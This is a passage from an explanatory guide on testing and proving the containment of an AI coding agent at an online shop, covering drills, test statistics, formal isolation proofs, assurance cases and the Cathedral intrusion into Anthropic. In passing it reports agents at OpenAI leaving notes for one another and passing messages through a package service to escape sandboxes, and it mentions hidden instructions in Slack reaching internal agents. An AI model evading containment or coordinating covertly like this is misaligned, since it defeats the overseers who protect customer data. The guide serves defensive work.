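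In the shop's earlier test, the reviewer raised alerts for 85 of 100 harmful commands, but every command still ran, so the alerts help only if the response stops the attack in time. If the response finishes before the attack does 85% of the time, as in the first version of the example, the reviewer and the response together contain about 72% of attacks (0.85 × 0.85). Against attacks eight times as fast, the figure falls to about 15%. Both calculations assume that the reviewer is equally likely to catch fast and slow attacks.

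Until the shop has rehearsed the stop, it doesn't know either figure, so it should not count the reviewer as a containment layer. In the fault tree, the reviewer fails if it misses the command or the stop comes too late.

The shop can rehearse its response in a closed test environment, with the layers that block attacks switched off and the reviewer's alerts as the only trigger. An AI agent then attacks at full speed from the position stated in the invariant, at an hour the responders don't expect. The response has worked if the agent loses all access before a marked record reaches the outside machine.

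In a rehearsal, responders have to carry out the stop, not just describe it. SANS asks how long an organisation would need to replace every credential, and when it last did so "for real rather than on paper". Responders who try this may find that replacing the database password also stops the checkout, or that the shutdown script needs a login that has expired. Automatic stops need the same rehearsal, with the control and its credentials kept where the agent can't access them.

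## Deciding how much evidence is enough

After making repairs, the online shop attacks its own system again, and no marked record gets out. Before giving the coding agent more freedom, the shop has to decide how far to trust that result. This depends on how many attacks the testers tried, what kinds they tried, and whether they would have noticed a leak.

### The rule of three

Suppose the testers make n independent attempts, each with the same unknown chance p of getting a record out. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record needs a lot of luck, and the shop can rule out any p for which that luck has a probability below 5%. The largest p that it can't rule out satisfies:

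(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 95% confidence, 300 clean attempts put the success rate below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or higher, a clean run of 300 would happen less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the shop knew before the test.

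| Clean attempts in testing | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance that an attacker with 1,000 independent tries succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | More than 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 58,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

The 63% is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 attempts without a breach can't distinguish a perfect boundary from one that a patient attacker would probably get through.

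To limit the attacker's chance of success to 5%, the shop needs about 58 clean tests for each try the attacker will get. It can reduce testing by limiting the number of tries. If the system suspends the agent after ten blocked attempts, the shop needs about 580 clean tests, compared with 58,000 if the attacker gets 1,000 tries. The suspension needs testing too, because it won't limit the attacker's tries if the attacker can start another agent.

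The shop has to count attempts against the assembled stack. Testing two layers 300 times each and multiplying the two 1% limits would take fewer attempts, but it works only if the layers miss independently, which Yang could not establish even for fixed rules and AI judges.

### Why real attempts break the rule

Suppose the shop reaches 3,000 attempts by running 50 attack scripts 60 times each. If each script gives the same result every time, the shop has effectively made only 50 trials, and the limit is about 6% instead of 0.1%. If chance partly determines each result, for example because an AI reviewer's answers vary, the limit is somewhere between the two.

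The trials also have to come from the right population. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that testers must generate each case with the probability it has in real operation, known as the operational profile, but an attacker has no stable profile. Suppose one possible command in a million breaks the sandbox. Testers who pick 3,000 commands at random will almost certainly miss it, and they will be correct to conclude that fewer than 0.1% of commands break the sandbox. But an attacker who finds the flaw by reading the sandbox's code can use that command every time.

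The rule works better for accidents than for deliberate escapes. If the shop replays tasks drawn at random from the agent's ordinary work, a clean record is fair evidence of how often the agent will stray on similar work. An agent that looks for a way out is harder to assess, even if the testers use the same model and the same tasks. At OpenAI, agents left notes for one another, so one success could make hundreds of later runs more likely to succeed.

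### The limits of testing

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how much testing can establish about software that must almost never fail. Its best-known example is the requirement that critical systems on airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. The requirement is reasonable, because at exactly that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

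Engineers can often test a physical structure at a few loads and trust it at the loads in between. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this does not work for software, because software fails on specific, unobvious combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress gets too high. A test result also applies only to the environment of the test, since the same program may be reliable at one site and unreliable at another.

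Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing continues. In tests of one command-and-control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 6,380 units of testing. After 130 failures and 74,364 units of testing, it was 1,054 units, so nearly 12 times as much testing had brought less than a fourfold improvement. This is probably because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault hardly matters to ordinary users, but an attacker who knows how to trigger it can do so immediately.

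Suppose one of the shop's 300 attempts succeeds. The 95% limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%. Once the shop fixes the flaw, the cautious choice is to restart the count from zero rather than count the other 299 attempts as clean, because a bad repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no upper limit to the harm such a repair might do, and they know of no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the system for a long time without a failure.

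Computers have since become much faster, and the shop could run 58,000 scripted attacks overnight. Littlewood and Strigini accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that simulation has eased the shortage of tests, but point out that doubts about the test equipment then matter more. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 10% chance that its boundary leaks and, separately, a 2% chance that its test equipment can't register a leak. Even after a million attacks with no leak registered, there is still about a 0.2% chance that the boundary leaks and the equipment can't register it. Running more attacks on the same equipment can't reduce that figure, but deliberately causing one leak would show whether the equipment works.

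Engineers disagree about what follows from these limits. Some whom Littlewood and Strigini respect refuse to put probabilities on design faults, and think such figures tempt people to delude themselves. Others conclude that if nobody can demonstrate the required figure, the best anyone can do is certify good practice. The international safety standard IEC 61508 combines the two attitudes. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of it highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, and another part states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

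Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can establish, because the limit depends on the system and the budget. For containment, the numbers are most useful for showing that a team has too little evidence. A low failure rate in random tests gives little assurance against an attacker who doesn't choose inputs at random.

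### Planting flaws to test the testers

A clean result is only as reliable as the testers' ability to find flaws. The shop can measure that ability by planting harmless flaws, without saying where or how many, and counting how many the testers find.

Suppose it plants 20 flaws and the testers find 15 of them, or 75%. They also find six real flaws. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, those six are about 75% of the real total:

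estimated real flaws = 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8

About two real flaws therefore remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted flaws, the testers' true detection rate could be from about 51% to 91%. That uncertainty alone means roughly one to six real flaws could remain.

If the testers find no real flaws, the formula gives zero no matter how bad the testers are, so the shop needs a different calculation. Suppose it put the chance of a serious flaw at 40% before the test. If the testers have a 75% chance of finding such a flaw and report nothing, the chance that one exists falls to about 14%. If they have only a 10% chance of finding it, the figure falls to 37.5%, and the shop has learned almost nothing. Likewise, a clean report from the best of the BuggyCart scanners would have been much stronger evidence than one from the worst.

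A small team might need to plant more flaws than it expects to establish that its testers are good. To show with 95% confidence that the testers find at least 90% of flaws, the team has to plant 29 and the testers have to find every one. Known incidents can serve the same purpose as planted flaws. Anthropic's second, much wider search of its transcripts found all four known break-ins again, but at 95% confidence that result only rules out a detection rate below about 47%.

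Planted flaws tend to be easier to find than real ones, because the person who plants them thinks of the same kinds of mistake as the testers. The shop can reduce this bias by bringing back faults from its own history. On a test copy, it could set the AI reviewer to warn without blocking, or move the filter's address list back to the host machine. These faults survived for a while in a real design, so they are a fairer sample than invented ones. The estimate still covers only flaws of roughly the kinds that somebody planted, which excludes a previously unknown flaw in a package service.

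### Proving isolation mathematically

Every rate above zero becomes dangerous if the attacker can try often enough. Confidence that a layer has no flaw at all doesn't wear away like this. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, set out a theory of certification that starts from such confidence. In terms of a sandbox, the reasoning is:

chance of surviving n attempts = P(no flaw) + P(flaw) × P(surviving n attempts if there is a flaw)

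The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first stays the same. If the shop has good reason to be 95% confident that its sandbox has no relevant flaw, the sandbox has at least a 95% chance of holding, whether the attacker tries ten times or ten million times.

The strongest reason for such confidence is a *formal proof*, a mathematical argument about a program with every step checked by a computer. The best-known example for isolation is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which program may use which memory and devices. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that its C code, about 8,700 lines, behaves as its specification describes. Later proofs showed that if the access rules keep two programs apart, one can't alter the other's data or read it through the channels that the proofs model. For some versions, researchers also extended the proof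 to the machine code that the processor runs, so a compiler error can't undermine it.

Hypervisors, which run several virtual machines on one computer, are larger and harder to verify. Researchers at Columbia University therefore moved the code that enforces isolation in KVM, the Linux hypervisor, into a small core and proved that the core protects each virtual machine's data. Amazon Web Services took a similar approach with its Nitro Isolation Engine, announced in December 2025, which separates customers' virtual machines on its newer processors. A small core makes the proof feasible and leaves less code to attack.

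Each of these proofs rests on assumptions, and an attacker is free to look for one that is false.

| Part of the system | What the proof of isolation covers | What somebody still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel or hypervisor core | The code follows its specification | That the specification rules out what the defenders fear |
| Processor and memory | Nothing, because the proof assumes they work as documented | Hardware flaws and the fixes for them |
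| Start-up and devices | Usually little or nothing | That the machine starts in the right state and no device can write to protected memory |
| Timing | Usually nothing | Whether one program can learn a secret by measuring delays |
| Access rules | The core enforces whatever rules it receives | That the rules themselves are right |

In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a processor flaw that broke such an assumption by letting programs read memory they were not allowed to read. The developers of seL4 had to add a workaround, although the proof contained no mistake.

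For the shop, the access rules are more likely to be the problem. If OpenAI's tests had run on a hypervisor proved correct, but its rules had let every run use the package service, the hypervisor would have enforced those rules while the agents passed messages through the service. A proof would also have held throughout the attack on Claude Cowork in which the files left through an approved address.

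Until recently, writing the proofs took too much work for most companies to use this method. The work on seL4 took about 20 person-years. In 2026, teams of AI agents began finishing very long machine-checked proofs in days or weeks, though the most prominent ones are in pure mathematics. A separate program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote the proof. Developers may soon be able to repeat a proof after every code change, which would help catch regressions.

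Faster proving doesn't help with the last column of the table. It may make one entry worse if the same AI agent writes both the specification and the proof. The agent could prove a statement that is true but too weak to matter, and the checker would accept it. People who understand the threat should write or at least review the specification, which is much shorter than the proof.

Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected evidence on how often proved properties fail in practice, so there was no good basis for deciding whether a proof deserves 95% confidence or 99.9%.

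A proved layer complements an ordinary one. Suppose the ordinary layer misses 10% of attacks and there is a 5% chance that the proved layer has a flaw. The chance that a randomly chosen attack gets past both is then at most 0.5%. Littlewood later showed with John Rushby that the two figures can be multiplied because whether the proved layer has a flaw doesn't depend on which attack arrives. An attacker who chooses carefully may beat the ordinary layer every time, but still has a 95% chance of finding no way through the proved one.

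### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

Real intrusions avoid one weakness of tests, because the defenders don't choose the route. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through software from outside suppliers (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Cathedral did the work under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, so it was a cross between a test and an intrusion.

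凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Washington Post* reporting, gives many details. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) includes Anthropic's main statement on detection.

| Question | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How hard was it? | The agents found a way in within 12 hours | Cathedral first spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success |
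| What did they reach? | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models | A limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, with some business contacts and basic account records |
| Did the researchers behave properly? | They kept access to data to the absolute minimum | They did not fully follow the programme's rules or disclose everything they had done |
| How much does it matter? | Flaws in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations | Cathedral overstated what the findings mean for national security |

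Each company has a reason to favour its own account. Cathedral sells AI security tools, has raised $160 million and wants government contracts, while Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, notes that Cathedral's report is still a draft and that nobody has named the suppliers or the flaws. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the newspaper's request and gave the nearest thing to an outside opinion. He thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed a difficult risk better.

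Anthropic says that the agents did not reach any model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model and probably the company's most valuable secret. Cathedral has not disputed this in the published accounts. Whether this counts as a success for the layers around the weights depends on whether the agents tried to get them. According to people familiar with the matter, Cathedral wanted to highlight the security problems of leading AI developers. That aim is consistent with going after the weights or with stopping once the agents had read some salaries. Cathedral's statement that it kept its access to a minimum suggests that it stopped early.

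If the agents never tried to move from the business systems towards the weights, the intrusion provides no evidence about the layers in between, just as the shop's outbound filter went untested when no attempts reached it. To count as evidence, an account of the intrusion would have to list the attempts made from inside the business systems and what stopped each one.

Cathedral reportedly had access to Slack, which some of Anthropic's internal AI agents also read. If an intruder could also post messages there, hidden instructions might reach those agents and whatever they have access to. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Cathedral's agents could post.

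The days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software are better evidence, because the agents clearly tried. They support the modest claim that this software withstood one team's agents for several days, but provide little evidence of how it would withstand a better-funded attacker with months to spend.

Evidence about the response is also incomplete. Tangermann quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before the start-up reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. This implies that monitoring did not flag all the activity. Without the times of the first entry, the first alert and the last successful action, outsiders cannot tell whether the response would have been fast enough against a thief. Anthropic did switch off the affected software until its suppliers confirmed a repair, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

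A single success is enough to refute the claim that an outsider can't get into Anthropic's business systems through a supplier's software, and Anthropic has confirmed that Cathedral got in that way. Whether a boundary would hold is still unknown if the intruder may never have tested it.

### Building an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system has some property. It starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each and records the remaining doubts. Regulators of dangerous industries often ask for an assurance case instead of a list of completed procedures, because following procedures doesn't show that the system is safe.

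The shop's main claim could be its invariant, that no customer record gets out and that a straying agent loses all access within 30 minutes. A short version of the case might look like this, again with invented results:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt | What would reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map includes every route to the records | Two teams drew it separately and compared results | A developer may have copied records somewhere new | A daily search for marked records outside the database |
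| The other layers hold if the sandbox fails | 100 attempts without the sandbox, and no record got out | No attempt reached the outbound filter | Attacks that start just in front of the filter |
| The testers would have found a leak | They found 15 of 20 planted flaws | Real flaws may be harder to find | Planting faults from the shop's own past |
| Staff can stop the agent in time | It lost access after 22 minutes in a drill at 2 a.m. on a Saturday | One drill may have been lucky | More drills, at bad moments and with ambiguous alerts |
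| The live system matches the one tested | Settings compared on the day of the test | The reviewer's supplier may change the model | Recording the model version with each answer, and testing again when it changes |

The main claim depends on all five rows. If the shop is 95% confident in each, its confidence in the main claim could be as low as 75%, because the five doubts of 5% add up if they never overlap. This lower limit holds whether or not the doubts are independent. The quickest way to improve the case is therefore to work on the most doubtful row. If the shop has run only one drill, for example, a third team's version of the map adds little.

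Separate pieces of evidence can also fail from a common cause. Clean reports from two different testers are worthless if both relied on the same collecting machine and it was not recording. A proof and a test that rely on the same mistaken specification have the same problem. The shop should list what each piece of evidence depends on, as it did for its layers.

A well-organised safety case can still fail to test whether a system is safe. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and 14 people died, an official review found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A shop whose agent has never leaked anything could easily make the same mistake. One protection is to have somebody outside the project write the column of doubts, and to let the agent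 run with real data only after that person accepts the answers.

### Which evidence counts for most

Evidence deserves more weight the more chances it gave the claim to fail. On that basis, the usual kinds run from weakest to strongest as follows:

| Rank | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policies, diagrams and suppliers' descriptions | Whether the control exists at all |
| 2 | Audited records and settings from the live system | Whether the control stops an attack |
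| 3 | Clean attack tests on the complete stack | Whether the layers behind the first one work, and whether the testers are any good |
| 4 | The same tests by people who also found most of the planted flaws | Whether the layers behind the first one work |
| 5 | Attacks with each layer removed in turn, by the shop's own team | Whether the team shares the designers' blind spots |
| 6 | Repeated attacks by independent testers, with layers removed, planted flaws and a fresh run after each change | Routes that nobody thought of, and attackers better than the testers |

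This ranking is a judgement, and a careless test of the sixth kind gives weaker evidence than a careful test of the fourth. The lower-ranked kinds are still necessary because only an audit is likely to find card numbers stored as plain text.

Formal proof doesn't fit on this scale because it is stronger evidence than any number of tests for the one property it covers, but no evidence about any other. A real intrusion belongs near the top if the intruder demonstrably tried to cross a boundary and failed, but near the bottom if the boundary stayed intact and nobody knows what the intruder tried.

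The shop should decide before testing which results would make it withdraw the claim that the agent can't get customer records out. Afterwards, everyone involved will have reasons to explain a bad result away. The claim should go if:

- a marked record reaches an outside machine, even once and even if nobody can reproduce it
- records get out when a single layer is off, if the claim was that the system survives the loss of any one layer
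- one account, machine or supplier turns out to control layers that the case treats as separate
- testers miss most of the planted flaws
- a drill misses the time limit, or an outsider notices a breach before the shop does
- somebody disproves an assumption behind a proof, such as how the processor behaves

Other events leave the claim unsupported without refuting it. After a new model version, a new supplier or a change to the network, the earlier tests are evidence about a different system. The claim also loses support if a daily test stopped running last month and nobody noticed. In these cases the shop should suspend the claim until it has repeated the tests.

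After withdrawing the claim, the shop might still have good evidence for a narrower one, for example that an attack would expose only one repository as long as the agent works on machines with no route to the database. It could then keep running the agent under that condition. Littlewood and Strigini also allow for accepting a less strict requirement early in a system's life, when there is little experience of it. They call this a question of acceptable risk, and object only when people stretch the technical evidence to avoid asking it. The decision at the shop should therefore go to someone who answers to the customers for their data, along with the list of doubts.
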